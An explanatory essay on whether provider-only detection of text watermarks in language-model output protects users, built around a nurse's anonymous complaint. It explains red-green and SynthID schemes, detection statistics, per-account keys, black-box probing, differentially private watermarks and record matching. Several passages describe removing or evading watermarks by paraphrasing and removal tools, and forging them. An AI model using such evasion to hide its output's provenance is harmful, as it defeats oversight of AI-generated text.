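# Whether a watermark that only the provider can check protects users when the provider can keep records

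## How a text watermark is checked, and what users might be protected from

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the wording a language model produces. Readers do not notice the pattern, but a program called a detector can test a text for it and measure its strength. The pattern depends on a secret number, the key, and in most schemes the detector needs the same key. The company that runs the model (the provider) therefore decides who can test a text.

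Several large providers now mark text this way. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) described SynthID-Text, the watermark Google puts in the output of its Gemini models, and Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) announced a version of the same method for Claude. European law is a large part of the reason. The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI output in machine-readable form, and the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Kalina Bontcheva, Anja Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) commits its signatories to watermarking free-form text longer than 200 tokens (words or parts of words). The Code also lets providers restrict the text detector to verified expert users, to compensate for watermarks being less reliable in shorter texts.

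If only the provider can run the detector, strangers can't test other people's writing for the watermark. It is less clear whether this restriction protects the model's users, because the provider may also keep records of their accounts, their prompts and the text it sent them.

Suppose a nurse uses a chatbot to draft a 500-token complaint (a few hundred words) about unsafe staffing and posts it anonymously. The hospital's managers would like to know whether a machine helped write it and, even more, who posted it.

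### How a key steers the choice of words

A language model writes one token at a time, from a vocabulary that typically holds 50,000 tokens or more. At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The provider's software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A watermark influences these draws, where several tokens would often fit about equally well.

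Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed the easiest scheme to follow. Before drawing each token, the software combines the key with the previous token and uses the result to seed a random number generator. The generator makes a new split of the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, in the simplest case of equal size. The software adds a fixed amount to the score of every green token and then draws as usual. Since the same key and previous token always give the same lists, anyone who holds the key can rebuild them from the text, without the model or the user's prompt.

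The effect depends on how predictable the next word is. With an added amount of 2, one of the settings that Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested, the odds of a green token against a red one rise by a factor of about 7.4. If two words were equally likely and only one of them is green, the green one now comes up 88% of the time. Predictable text carries much less of the watermark. If the model gave "Obama" a probability of 99.9% after "Barack", the word keeps a probability above 99% even when it is red and every alternative is green.

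### Testing the nurse's complaint

The detector goes through the text, rebuilds the lists at each position and counts the green tokens. Someone who knows nothing of the lists should hit green about half the time, as with a fair coin. The detector then measures how far the actual count lies above that expectation, in units of the spread that chance alone would produce. For a text of T tokens, of which G are green, with half the vocabulary green at each step, the measure is

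z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4).

Suppose 300 of the complaint's 500 tokens are green. An unmarked text of that length would average 250 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √125, or 11.18. The z-score is therefore (300 − 250) / 11.18 = 4.47, and an unmarked text would score at least that high about 4 times in a million.

That figure is the chance that an unmarked text reaches the score. The chance that the nurse wrote the complaint unaided is a different number, because it also depends on how common marked texts are among those tested. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use z = 4 as an example threshold for calling a text watermarked, which gives a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. A company that ran this test on a million unmarked posts would still flag about 30 of them.

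A shorter text gives weaker evidence. If the nurse had posted only 100 tokens, 60 of them green, the share of green would be the same, but z would be just 2, a score that about one in 44 unmarked texts reaches by chance. Repetition can also distort the score, because the calculation treats each token as an independent coin toss. If "staffing" happens to be green after "unsafe" and the complaint uses the phrase ten times, a naive detector counts ten green tokens when there is only one piece of evidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated pair only once.

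In the paper's experiments, which used a small open model and texts of about 200 tokens, an average of 159.5 tokens were green, and 98.4% of the watermarked texts passed the threshold of 4. The texts that failed were mostly predictable passages, such as near-copies of human text that the model had memorised. At the same rate, an unedited 500-token complaint would have about 400 green tokens and a z of 13.4. Heavy rewriting that left a third of the adjacent token pairs intact would reduce the count to roughly the nurse's 300. A text can therefore test positive even if a person wrote most of its words.

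### Watermarks that leave the odds unchanged on average

The red-green scheme makes green words more common than the model would have made them, which can reduce quality somewhat. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, note that production systems use another family of schemes, which preserve the model's probabilities on average over all possible keys. The idea goes back to 2022, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working at OpenAI, proposed in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* that the random draw used to pick each token be replaced with a pseudorandom one. Pseudorandom numbers look random to everyone except the key holder, who can compute them again. If several tokens are equally likely, the software gives each a keyed number and picks the highest, which looks to the user like an ordinary random choice. The key holder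 can later add up the chosen tokens' numbers over the whole text and find that the total is too large to be due to chance.

SynthID-Text does this with a tournament. In a one-round tournament, the software draws two candidate tokens from the model's probabilities. The key and the last few tokens assign a 0 or a 1 to every token in the vocabulary, and the candidate with the higher number wins, with ties broken at random. Suppose the model rates "grey" and "overcast" at 50% each. If the key gives "grey" a 1 and "overcast" a 0, "grey" loses only when both candidates are "overcast", so it is chosen 75% of the time. If the numbers are reversed, it is chosen 25% of the time, and if they are equal, 50%. Averaged over all keys, "grey" is still chosen 50% of the time. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds in their experiments. Ratings from nearly 20 million live Gemini responses confirmed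 that the watermark preserved quality.

The odds are unchanged only on average over keys. A provider uses a particular key, which does shift the odds at each spot. Han and Hashimoto (2026) point out in *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* that this shift makes strong detection possible. So a watermark can leave the quality of the nurse's complaint unharmed and still put plenty of evidence in it. The detector averages the 0s and 1s over the text and checks whether the result is too high for chance, much as the red-green test does with its count.

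### Who can run the test, and what a positive result proves

In private detection, the test needs a secret key, so only the provider and those it authorises can run it. The provider can give others access without sharing the key by keeping the detector on its own servers and answering their queries. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes an arrangement of this sort, a private preview for eligible organisations such as regulators, law enforcement, media and researchers. In public detection, anyone can run the test with a detector or key that the provider has released.

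Detecting a watermark does not prove that only the provider could have put it there. *DHMark* (Fu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "public verifiability" for schemes in which outsiders can check the evidence while the ability to create it stays controlled. The red-green scheme cannot offer this, because the knowledge needed to find the pattern is also enough to produce it. Anyone with the key and enough patience could write a complaint without a model, choosing green words so that it tested positive. Keeping the key secret stops most such forgers, but not the provider, which can mark any text it likes. An outsider who learns that the nurse's complaint tested positive therefore has to take the provider's word both for the result and for where the pattern came from. Digital signatures are one way to separate checking from creating, since one party can make them and everyone can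 check them.

Even a watermark that nobody else could have made doesn't prove that a whole document came from the same source. Fu and colleagues observe that a long enough marked passage remains valid evidence after someone copies it into another document. Someone malicious could copy two paragraphs from the nurse's complaint, add a false accusation against a colleague and post the result, and the detector might well flag it.

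### Protection from whom, and for what

Whether private detection "protects users" depends on whom they need protection from and what they want. A stranger with a grudge, the provider and a court that can demand documents are very different opponents. The nurse may want to hide the chatbot's part in the complaint, or may want only to stay anonymous. Later, the nurse may want to establish where a text came from, for instance to disown a forged second complaint.

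| | Hiding that AI was used | Hiding who used it | Confirming or disputing an origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strangers**, such as the hospital | Can the hospital test the complaint itself? | Would a positive test lead it to the nurse? | Can the nurse show the hospital that a text did or did not come from the chatbot? |
| **The provider** | Can the provider recognise the complaint as its model's work? | Can it connect the complaint to the nurse's account? | Can the nurse check the provider's verdict without trusting the provider? |
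| **Authorities**, such as police or a court | Can they have the complaint tested? | Can they obtain records that name the account holder? | Can the nurse challenge a test result that they rely on? |

The wishes in the columns can conflict. A detector open to everyone would help the nurse dispute the forged complaint, but it would also let the hospital detect that a chatbot was used on the real one.

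### The case for keeping detection private, and the case against

For the nurse, the most important argument for private detection is that strangers cannot scan people's writing. With a public detector, an employer could test every staff email, review and anonymous post at almost no cost. With a private one, the hospital has to ask for access. But the hospital can still use commercial AI detectors, which need no key because they look for typical features of machine prose. Dathathri and colleagues describe these detectors as inconsistent and note that they may wrongly flag certain groups more often, including non-native speakers. A nurse who wrote every word in a second language could be more likely to be wrongly flagged by such a tool than by a watermark test.

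Secrecy also makes the mark harder to remove. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a 1,000-token text in the strictest version of their scheme, where every token starts out green, and let an attacker change 200 tokens. An attacker who knows the lists can turn up to 400 tokens red, since each change can also spoil the following token, which lowers z to 6.3. An attacker without the lists turns about 200 red, which leaves z near 19. This difference helps the provider, and teachers or fact-checkers who rely on the mark. It hardly protects the nurse who wants to hide the chatbot's part, since she would be better off with a detector to edit against.

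Forgery is different because its victims can include users. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024) tells developers to store their watermark settings securely and privately, since others may otherwise be able to copy the mark. Milis and colleagues give the example of inserting a name into a defamatory sentence and blaming the provider. They add that removal and forgery are both already possible without a detector, with some damage to the text, and that researchers had assumed a public detector adds to the danger without measuring it. A provider also has to work to keep its key secret. Kirchenbauer and colleagues warn that an attacker can work out the lists by tabulating which tokens tend to follow which, and that a provider who opens its detector to queries has to watch for people submitting many small variants of one text.

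Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, make two objections to watermarks that only the provider can check. The first concerns privacy. Anyone who wants a text tested has to show it to the provider, which is awkward if the text is, in their example, a summary of someone's medical record. The nurse would have the same problem in checking whether the edited complaint still carries the mark, because the provider would see the text just before it was posted anonymously. The second objection is conflict of interest. If a court has to decide whether a provider's model produced some harmful text, it makes little sense to let the accused provider run the only test.

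A provider that wants to convince the court has trouble too. *PVMark* (2025) describes a model owner who goes to court over misuse of its model and has to expose the secret key to prove the watermark is there. If the owner publishes the key, others can remove the watermark or falsely claim it as their own. If the owner withholds the key, others have little reason to believe the result. Restricted access has also frustrated people with ordinary reasons to check. Aaronson, in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, complains that Google limited detection so heavily that its watermark was of little use to academics who suspect students of cheating. Those academics are strangers scanning other people's writing, which the first argument for secrecy is meant to prevent.

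The most important objection for the nurse is that a provider that runs the only detector may also keep records, which can show who posted the complaint, and that is what the hospital wants to know. In his 2022 lecture, Aaronson considered storing all of a model's outputs in a database and looking texts up there. He thought this would raise serious privacy concerns, but that it "might even have to be done" in high-stakes cases involving law enforcement. A provider with such a database could search for the complaint without the watermark key.

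## Working out what the watermark itself says about a user

If the nurse drafted the complaint with Claude, the text probably carries Anthropic's watermark, and anyone with access to the detector could learn that Claude helped write it. Whether they could also learn something about the nurse depends on what the provider encoded in the watermark. Anthropic says that its watermark "carries no identifying information" and that nobody can trace it to a person, an organisation or a chat. Other watermarks can contain information that identifies an account, though, and a reader couldn't tell them apart from Anthropic's.

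### What Claude's watermark can show

Anthropic announced the watermark on a help page in August 2026. In *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text*, Keverenge (2026) reported on 11 August that the watermark would apply worldwide, although European law had prompted it. A few days later, Anthropic explained that it did not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark to one region.

The mark works at the level of the model, so it appears in the chat app, in the coding tools and in text that businesses generate through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. Anthropic's help page now lists 19 models, going back to Claude Opus 3. For six of the older ones, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control the random draw. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* gave 2 December as the deadline for older models to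 comply with the law. The nurse can't avoid the mark by switching to another Claude product or by living outside the EU.

Claude's version of SynthID-Text may differ in detail from Google's. Raschka explains the published method in *How Claude’s Text Watermarking Works* but does not know whether Anthropic follows it exactly.

How strongly the watermark shows depends on how many of the words Claude chose. If the nurse wrote the complaint in Polish and had Claude translate it, Claude chose every English word, so the translation carries a full watermark even though all the ideas are hers. If she wrote it in English and asked Claude only to correct the spelling and grammar, nearly every word is still her own. Suppose Claude changed 20 of the 500 tokens and all 20 were green. The other 480 would average 240 green, for a total of 260. That gives a z-score of 0.89, which is below any sensible detection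 threshold.

Axios warned that press officers who use Claude only to tidy a human draft could add an AI watermark to it, and the help page also says proofreading may add marks. Anthropic's longer explanation says a light edit may leave too little of the watermark to detect. Both can be true, because a positive result is more likely with longer texts and heavier edits. But a positive result doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it.

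Predictable wording carries little of the watermark, so Anthropic expects to find less of it in computer code, apart from the comments, than in other writing. For the same reason, a complaint full of shift times, ward names and staffing figures would carry less evidence of the watermark than an equally long one in free prose.

A negative result means little, because the text may be too short for the watermark to be detected, somebody may have rewritten it, or it may come from another company's model, which has its own key or no watermark.

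A watermark that doesn't identify the user on its own can still help someone find them. If the hospital got hold of a positive result and knew that only three of the ward's 40 nurses use Claude, its list of suspects would shrink from 40 to three. This could happen even if Anthropic kept its promise fully.

### How users reacted

Some subscribers cancelled. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic's AI watermark already has removal tools*, reported that US searches for "AI watermark remover" rose 60% in a week. Guillaume Meyer, an entrepreneur in Paris, built the first version of a removal tool in about five hours, and it soon had more than 14,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, a rough measure of interest. The tool strips hidden characters and metadata, then rewrites the text. Anthropic says it adds no hidden characters, so only the rewriting can affect the mark in Claude's text, and it isn't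 guaranteed to work. Raschka expects people to run Claude's output through a second, smaller model on their own computers, and expects the result to read slightly worse.

The critics had different objections. Meyer told reporters that he favours attribution but dislikes a mark that treats authorship as yes-or-no. Anthropic more or less concedes his point when it says the test can't distinguish writing from heavy editing.

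Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, objects to the change in wording, arguing that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing and that a writing tool should always pick the best word. Gruber accepts compromises for speed and cost, because those serve the user, but not a loss of quality to embed hidden clues about a text's origin.

Anthropic responds that chance already settled the choice between "grey" and "overcast" before there was a watermark, and that only the source of the randomness has changed. It also reports that its internal tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability. This response addresses concerns about quality well, since an unmarked model doesn't search for the one best synonym either. It is less convincing about the watermark's purpose, because the mark does serve regulators and readers more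 than the person who is writing.

Han and Hashimoto mention accusations of surveillance and concentrated power, and a wider fear that companies could use hidden signals in text to watch their users. Anthropic replies that nothing in the watermark or its key would let anyone recover information about a user, an organisation or a chat. This is Anthropic's account of its own design, which the mathematics of watermarking doesn't require.

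### Two ways to make a watermark name its user

Claude's watermark, as Anthropic describes it, is a zero-bit watermark, which carries no message and shows only that a given model was probably involved. A multi-bit watermark also carries a message, which could be an account number. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible messages, so 20 bits can distinguish about a million accounts, and 30 bits about a billion.

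The red-green scheme needs only a small change to carry such a number. The software assigns every token position to one of the 20 bits. It favours the green list as before where the bit is 1, and the red list where the bit is 0. The key holder later groups the tokens by bit and checks which colour is more common in each group. In the nurse's 500-token complaint, every bit gets 25 tokens. If a token shows the favoured colour 80% of the time, about the rate Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured, the key holder will read all 20 bits correctly in more than 99% of texts.

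As a text is edited, the account number becomes unreadable before the watermark becomes undetectable. If heavy rewriting leaves only 60% of the tokens in the favoured colour, the chance of reading all 20 bits correctly falls to about 4%. But on average about 17 of the 20 bits would still be right, and if the provider assigns account numbers at random, only about one in 780 would match the damaged number that closely. An investigator who compared the damaged number with those of the ward's 40 nurses would usually find the right person.

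Account numbers in a watermark also make forgery more harmful. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (2024) points out that someone who can imitate such a watermark can incriminate a particular user, whereas an ordinary forgery would only embarrass the provider.

A provider can also identify users with a zero-bit watermark by giving each account its own key. The watermark doesn't encode an account number, but the provider knows which account each key belongs to. To attribute a text, it runs the detector once with each key and picks the account with the highest score, if that score passes a threshold. Aremu, Zhang and Lukas (2026), in *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive*, tested this method with nine text watermarks, including SynthID-Text, and up to 16 accounts. For each watermark, the method identified the right account for at least 96% of the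 texts.

The search is harder for a real provider, which has far more than 16 accounts. Aremu and colleagues set each threshold so that 1% of the texts made with other keys would pass it. With a million keys, the same setting would wrongly match about 10,000 accounts to a single text, so the provider would have to require a much higher score. The nurse's unedited complaint, with a z of 13.4, would still match only one account. The rewritten version scores 4.47, which about four in a million unrelated keys would reach by chance, so the provider would have about five candidates, including the nurse.

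Individual keys could also expose users to people who have no detector, because each key leaves patterns of wording that a classifier can learn. Aremu and colleagues tested this by training a classifier on texts with known authors, which an outsider could collect. With 16 accounts under the red-green scheme, the classifier identified the source of a new text 11% of the time after 100 training texts per account and 73% of the time after 4,000, compared with 6% for guessing. It did hardly better than guessing when all accounts shared one key or when there was no watermark, so it must have been picking up differences between the keys.

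The hospital would struggle to repeat this. It would need thousands of texts that the nurse is known to have produced with the same chatbot, and the researchers do not claim that such collections exist for ordinary users. Their classifier for a single target account found all 100 of that account's texts but also flagged 48 of 1,500 others. At that rate, a hospital looking for one post by the nurse among 1,500 by other people would have about 49 candidates. Aremu and colleagues suspect that schemes that preserve the model's probabilities on average leak less to outsiders, but they have not tested this.

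A provider with records can already find out who generated a text. Aremu and colleagues argue that individual keys still add a risk, because the records stay with the provider while the watermark goes wherever the text goes. Someone who once received the keys and a list of their owners could go on attributing new posts without asking the provider again.

Intermediate arrangements are also possible, such as one key for each customer organisation. If the nurse had used the hospital's subscription, a test would then show that the complaint came from inside the hospital, but not which employee wrote it. Anthropic's promise covers organisations, so it excludes this too.

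### Whether an outsider can tell a shared key from individual keys

The complaint alone won't reveal which kind of watermark it carries. Someone who can put questions to the model has more to go on.

Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, found a way to detect a watermark by prompting the model. They ask it to complete a sentence that begins with something like "I bought", followed by a repeated digit, with a random fruit from a short list. In a red-green scheme, the digits just before the fruit determine which fruits are green, and the verb further back has no effect. If the model's preference among the fruits changes with the digit in the same way for every verb, there is a watermark. Their most expensive test cost less than $3 on average. In 2024 the tests found no watermark in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro, and the researchers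 later studied SynthID-Text too.

In *Can Watermarked LLMs Be Identified by Users via Crafted Prompts?*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2024) tell the model to write a meaningless string such as "abcd" and then name a country with a large population. The string fixes the tokens that feed into the key's calculation, so repeating the request shows how the key tilts the answers. They then change the string and check whether the answers to two similar questions shift in the same way. On one small model, the similarity of the shifts (1 would mean identical) was 0.02 without a watermark, 0.37 with a red-green watermark and 0.88 with Aaronson's scheme.

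Both teams wanted to know whether a model has a watermark, which is already known in Claude's case. Neither compared accounts, but their methods suggest how to do it. The nurse and a friend could each use their own account, with identical settings, to ask the model for the same fixed string followed by one of two words it is about equally likely to produce. After a hundred repetitions, they would know which word each account favours and could then try another string.

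If the accounts share a key, they should favour the same word after every string. Two unrelated keys would agree about half the time, so they would agree ten times in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts. The test would usually detect account numbers embedded as messages too, since they also change which words the software favours.

A clear and repeatable disagreement would be strong evidence against a promise like Anthropic's, once the two had ruled out innocent causes such as different saved preferences. Agreement would be much weaker evidence that the promise was being kept. *A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models* (2024) describes a scheme that can nest several secret keys, so an individual key could operate underneath a shared one. The test would miss the individual key if it worked on longer stretches of text than the test holds fixed.

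A provider could also reserve individual keys for a few accounts that interest it, or introduce them later. It could draw from a pool of keys at random for each answer, which Liu and colleagues propose as a way to hide a watermark from tests like theirs. Some designs are in theory undetectable with any feasible number of queries, although Gloaguen and colleagues did not yet consider them practical. Querying can therefore catch a provider that breaks its promise carelessly, but finding nothing doesn't show that the provider is keeping it.

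To confirm the promise, an auditor would have to inspect the code that picks a key for each request and any table that links keys to accounts, then check that the provider is running that same code. Aremu and colleagues ask providers to disclose how finely they divide keys among users, how long each key stays in use, and who can access the detectors and the table. Anthropic has disclosed some of this. It rules out any link to users or organisations, and it refers to "our key" in the singular. But neither its announcement nor its help page mentions an outside audit, so users have to take the company's word for it.

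Anthropic's public statement is some evidence because it is specific, and a test costing a few dollars might disprove it if it were false and the company had been careless. A single key is also simpler for a company that offers its detector to other organisations, because each test then needs one calculation instead of millions. The nurse would still have to trust that Anthropic is being honest and won't change its policy.

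### A watermark that limits what one text can prove

In November 2026, Han and Hashimoto proposed a watermark that limits how much anyone, even someone who holds the key, can learn from a single text. They argue that regulators often need to know only how much of a large body of text comes from AI, which doesn't require a reliable verdict on each text.

Survey researchers have long used a similar technique for embarrassing questions. Respondents answer partly at random, so a "yes" to a question about illegal drugs proves little about the person who gave it. But the researchers know the odds, so they can estimate from all the answers together how common drug use is.

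Han and Hashimoto's software gives one colour to a whole text instead of colouring each token. It feeds the text and the key into a function that produces a random-looking number, and the text is green if the number falls below a cut-off and red otherwise. In the simplest case, half of all possible texts are green. The software then uses a form of rejection sampling to decide which of the model's drafts reaches the user. It always delivers a green draft, but delivers a red one only with probability e^−ε. If it discards the draft, the model starts again.

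The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the watermark. At ε = 1, a red draft is kept 37% of the time, so about 73% of the texts users receive are green, compared with 50% of unmarked texts. The model writes about 1.5 drafts per answer on average.

The procedure comes with a guarantee, which is a version of what computer scientists call local differential privacy. Let p(y) be the probability that the unmarked model writes a text y, and q(y) the probability that the marked model writes it with a given key. For every text and every key,

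e^−ε · p(y) ≤ q(y) ≤ e^ε · p(y).

Suppose the hospital's managers think there is a 30% chance that the complaint came from the chatbot, or odds of 3 to 7. Evidence multiplies these odds by the probability of seeing it if the suspicion is right, divided by the probability of seeing it if the suspicion is wrong. At ε = 1, the watermark can multiply the odds by at most e, or about 2.72. This raises them to at most 1.16 to 1, a probability of 54%.

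If half of all texts were green, the managers would learn even less. A marked text is green with probability 73% and an unmarked one with probability 50%, so a green label multiplies the odds that a text is marked by 1.46, which raises the probability from 30% to 39%. A red label would lower it to 19%. Higher values of ε weaken the guarantee considerably, but a green label can at most double the odds as long as half of all texts are green.

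| ε | Share of marked texts that are green | A 30% suspicion after a green label | The most the guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 39% | 54% |
| 2 | 88% | 43% | 76% |
| 3 | 95% | 45% | 90% |

Since the guarantee holds for every key, it also limits what individual keys could reveal. Han and Hashimoto show that one text can raise the probability of any key by a factor of at most e^(2ε), which is 7.4 at ε = 1. If a provider secretly gave each of a million accounts its own key, the complaint could raise the probability that it came from the nurse's account from one in a million to at most about seven in a million. She would no longer need to trust the provider to use a single key, but she would need to trust it to run only this scheme.

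#### What the watermark can still measure

The labels become useful in large numbers. At ε = 1, the share of marked texts in a collection is roughly

(share of green texts − 0.50) / (0.73 − 0.50).

If 1,092 of 2,000 posts (54.6%) on a nurses' forum were green, about a fifth of the posts would have come from the chatbot.

Han and Hashimoto tested the method on C4, a large collection of web text. They mixed marked and unmarked continuations of its passages, 2,000 at a time, and estimated the marked share at ε = 1. The mean squared error was 0.0019, or a typical error of about 4 percentage points. A harder test used only 100 essays, all written to the same prompt. The mean squared error was 0.0113, or a typical error of about 11 points, even with the weaker protection of ε = 2. The estimates were less accurate for programming tasks, because a model has fewer ways to answer them and the software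 has fewer drafts to choose between.

So a school could estimate roughly how common chatbot essays are in a year group of 100, but a teacher with one suspicious essay would learn almost nothing. The scheme is also fragile, because changing a single token in the part of the text that the software colours amounts to drawing a new colour at random. That helps the nurse if she edits her complaint, but it also means that a survey of edited texts would give too low an estimate of how many came from AI.

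#### Where the protection ends

The guarantee applies to each text separately. Suppose the hospital knows that one person wrote ten anonymous posts and used the chatbot either for all of them or for none. The combined evidence could then multiply the odds that the person used it by up to e^10, or about 22,000, which is enough to turn a 30% suspicion into near certainty.

The usual result is again milder when half of all texts are green. Ten marked posts would typically include seven green ones, raising the suspicion from 30% to about 49%. A hundred posts, 73 of them green, would multiply the odds by nearly 60,000. Han and Hashimoto acknowledge that their watermark does not guarantee privacy to someone who uses the model repeatedly. A nurse who posts once would have good protection, but would gradually lose it by writing a weekly blog under a pseudonym.

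The bound also covers only what the watermark adds. A commercial AI detector can still flag the complaint for typical machine phrasing. A provider that has stored the text it sent to the nurse can search its records for the complaint, whatever the value of ε.

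## Working out what the provider's records add

Anthropic's watermark may contain nothing about the nurse, but her request reached the server through an identifiable account. If the provider saved the answer together with the account, it can trace the complaint to her through what is called record matching.

### From a posted text to an account

Each time the model answers, the provider's software saves the output with the account and the time, and adds it to an index. For every short run of words, the index lists the outputs that contain it. When somebody submits the complaint, the software looks up its runs of words, collects the outputs that share many of them, and compares the most likely matches with the complaint in full. If one is identical, its database record shows the nurse's account and the minute she received the draft.

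A match on a long text is almost certainly correct. If each of the 500 tokens carries one bit of uncertainty, as if the model had tossed a coin between two equally good words, the whole text carries 500 bits, and the model could have answered the same prompt in about 2^500 ways. Singling out one person among eight billion takes only 33 bits, since 2^33 is about 8.6 billion. Even if the words themselves reveal nothing about the nurse, the provider can identify the nurse from its record of who received the text.

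Posting only part of the draft would not help her much. At the same one bit per token, a single untouched paragraph of 70 tokens is usually enough for the provider to find the draft in its records. In a database of 24 billion outputs of 500 tokens each, the chance that at least one unrelated output contains the same 70 tokens is about one in 100 million.

This reasoning assumes that the model's answers are random. In his 2022 lecture, Aaronson explained that answers to the same prompt usually vary if a setting called temperature is above zero. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so two nurses who sent the same prompt could receive the same complaint. Some answers vary little at any temperature. Aaronson's example is a list of the first hundred prime numbers, which the model would give to anyone who asked. If the nurse kept only a stock opening such as "I am writing to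 raise a concern about patient safety", the search might return thousands of accounts.

Records can also reveal light use of a chatbot that a watermark test would miss, because a stored output may be the user's own writing. If the nurse wrote the complaint herself and asked Claude only to correct the spelling, Claude's answer would repeat the whole text with the corrections. The watermark would be too weak to detect, but the stored answer would match the corrected complaint word for word.

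The provider's records can also point to the wrong person. If a hospital manager pastes the published complaint into the chatbot and asks for a clean copy, the provider gains a matching record under the manager's account. That record is dated later than the post, so it can't be the source, but an investigator who doesn't check the date could miss this.

### Finding a text that someone has rewritten

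If the nurse rewrites the draft, an exact search may fail and the provider has to look for a close match. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to do this. The method was meant to detect whether a model wrote a text, which doesn't require account names. But if each entry in the records has an account attached, the same search also identifies a user's account.

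They tried two measures of closeness. The first turns each output into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The software does the same with the submitted text and finds its best match:

score = the largest value of (y′ · yᵢ) / (|y′| |yᵢ|) over all stored outputs i.

Here y′ is the vector of the submitted text and yᵢ is the vector of a stored output. An identical text scores 1, and the software flags any text whose score passes a threshold. The second measure uses BM25, an older search-engine formula that matches shared words, giving rare ones more weight. For the nurse's complaint, the name of an unusual drug would count for more than the word "hospital". The software then scores the best match by how many words it shares with the submitted text.

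To test both, Krishna and colleagues built DIPPER, a model that rewrites whole paragraphs and can also reorder them. They set every detector to flag 1% of human-written texts. After DIPPER rewrote GPT-2's answers at its strongest setting, a red-green watermark test caught 55.8% of them. A BM25 search through 3,000 stored outputs caught 97.8%. When the database also held two other models' answers to the same questions, BM25 still caught 95.2%, while the vector search caught 75.4%.

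In a larger test with 15 million stored outputs, BM25 found 97.3% of the paraphrases of book-like text and 80.4% of those of Wikipedia-like text, down from 98.3% and 90.0% with one million outputs. The search found less than a quarter of the paraphrases when it had only 20 words to search with, but did much better with about 50 or more.

A large provider's database would be far bigger than 15 million outputs. Krishna and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT was receiving about 2 billion visits a month in 2023. At 500 tokens per visit, a month of answers would take up about 5 terabytes, and a search would take 130 seconds on a laptop, so storage and search time are no great obstacle. The search's accuracy is harder to estimate, because only a provider is likely to have billions of outputs to test it on. The provider can make the search easier by narrowing the dates. If the complaint describes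 a shift on 20 May and appeared on 3 June, the provider only needs to search those two weeks of outputs.

A close match is riskier for an innocent user than an exact one. The researchers counted a text as found if any stored output was similar enough, so their results don't show how often the best match came from the right source. A false positive rate of 1% is about 300 times that of a watermark test with a threshold of z = 4. If police submitted 1,000 posts people had written without a chatbot, about ten would match some user's output. Krishna and colleagues say that even 1% is probably too high in practice. A close match is a reason to read the two texts side by side, but it shouldn't be enough by itself to name somebody.

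Repeated rewriting weakens the search considerably. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, describes an experiment in which five rounds of paraphrasing cut detection accuracy by 75%. It is unclear whether the texts that the search missed still had their original meaning. If they did not, the nurse would have escaped the search by posting a different complaint.

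### The privacy of everyone else in the database

Aaronson worried that a provider with such a database might not be able to reveal whether its model wrote a text without also revealing how other people had been using the model. If the hospital had access to the search, it could submit an invented complaint about night shifts on Ward 7 and learn from a positive answer that somebody had probably asked the chatbot for something similar. A watermark test with a shared key can't leak other people's texts in this way, because it uses only the key and the text submitted.

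Krishna and colleagues suggest letting only trusted people such as teachers search the database, limiting the number of searches, and answering only yes or no. They also suggest removing private details from the stored text. The first three precautions protect users from outsiders but don't limit the provider's own access to the database.

Record matching also gives the provider a reason to store more than outputs. A user can avoid leaving one long output in the database by asking for a text in small pieces. Krishna and colleagues reply that the provider can also store the prompts and search them together with the outputs, since each new prompt would contain the pieces written so far. This would improve the search, but prompts often reveal more than outputs. The nurse's prompts might contain her name, her manager's name and the reason she is afraid to complain openly.

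### The complaint with and without a watermark and records

Suppose the nurse posts the 500-token draft unedited. The provider uses the same key for all users and doesn't let the hospital check for the watermark or search the records. An investigator is someone whose questions the provider does answer, voluntarily or under a court order.

| | The hospital | The provider | An investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
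| **No watermark, no records** | At most a guess from a commercial AI detector | At most a similar guess | Nothing useful from the provider |
| **Watermark only** | The same guess | Its model was very probably involved, but any user could have been the one | Which provider's model was probably involved |
| **Records only** | The same guess | The account, the time and any saved prompt | The account, after finding the right provider |
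| **Watermark and records** | The same guess | The account, and a sign of how many words the model chose | The right provider, and then the account |

Private detection works as its supporters promise in the hospital's column, where neither the watermark nor the records help the hospital. But if the hospital persuades the police to investigate or gets a court to order disclosure, the last column applies, and there the records make the biggest difference. A nurse who mainly wants to stay anonymous therefore has more reason to worry about the saved chat than about the watermark.

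An account doesn't necessarily identify one person. It may lead to the nurse through an email address or a payment card, or it may be a login she shares with three colleagues.

### Whether the watermark adds anything once records exist

A provider that has the draft on file doesn't need a watermark to find the nurse. The records are more specific than a watermark, and they held up better against paraphrasing in the tests by Krishna and colleagues. For the provider's own purposes, a watermark adds almost nothing.

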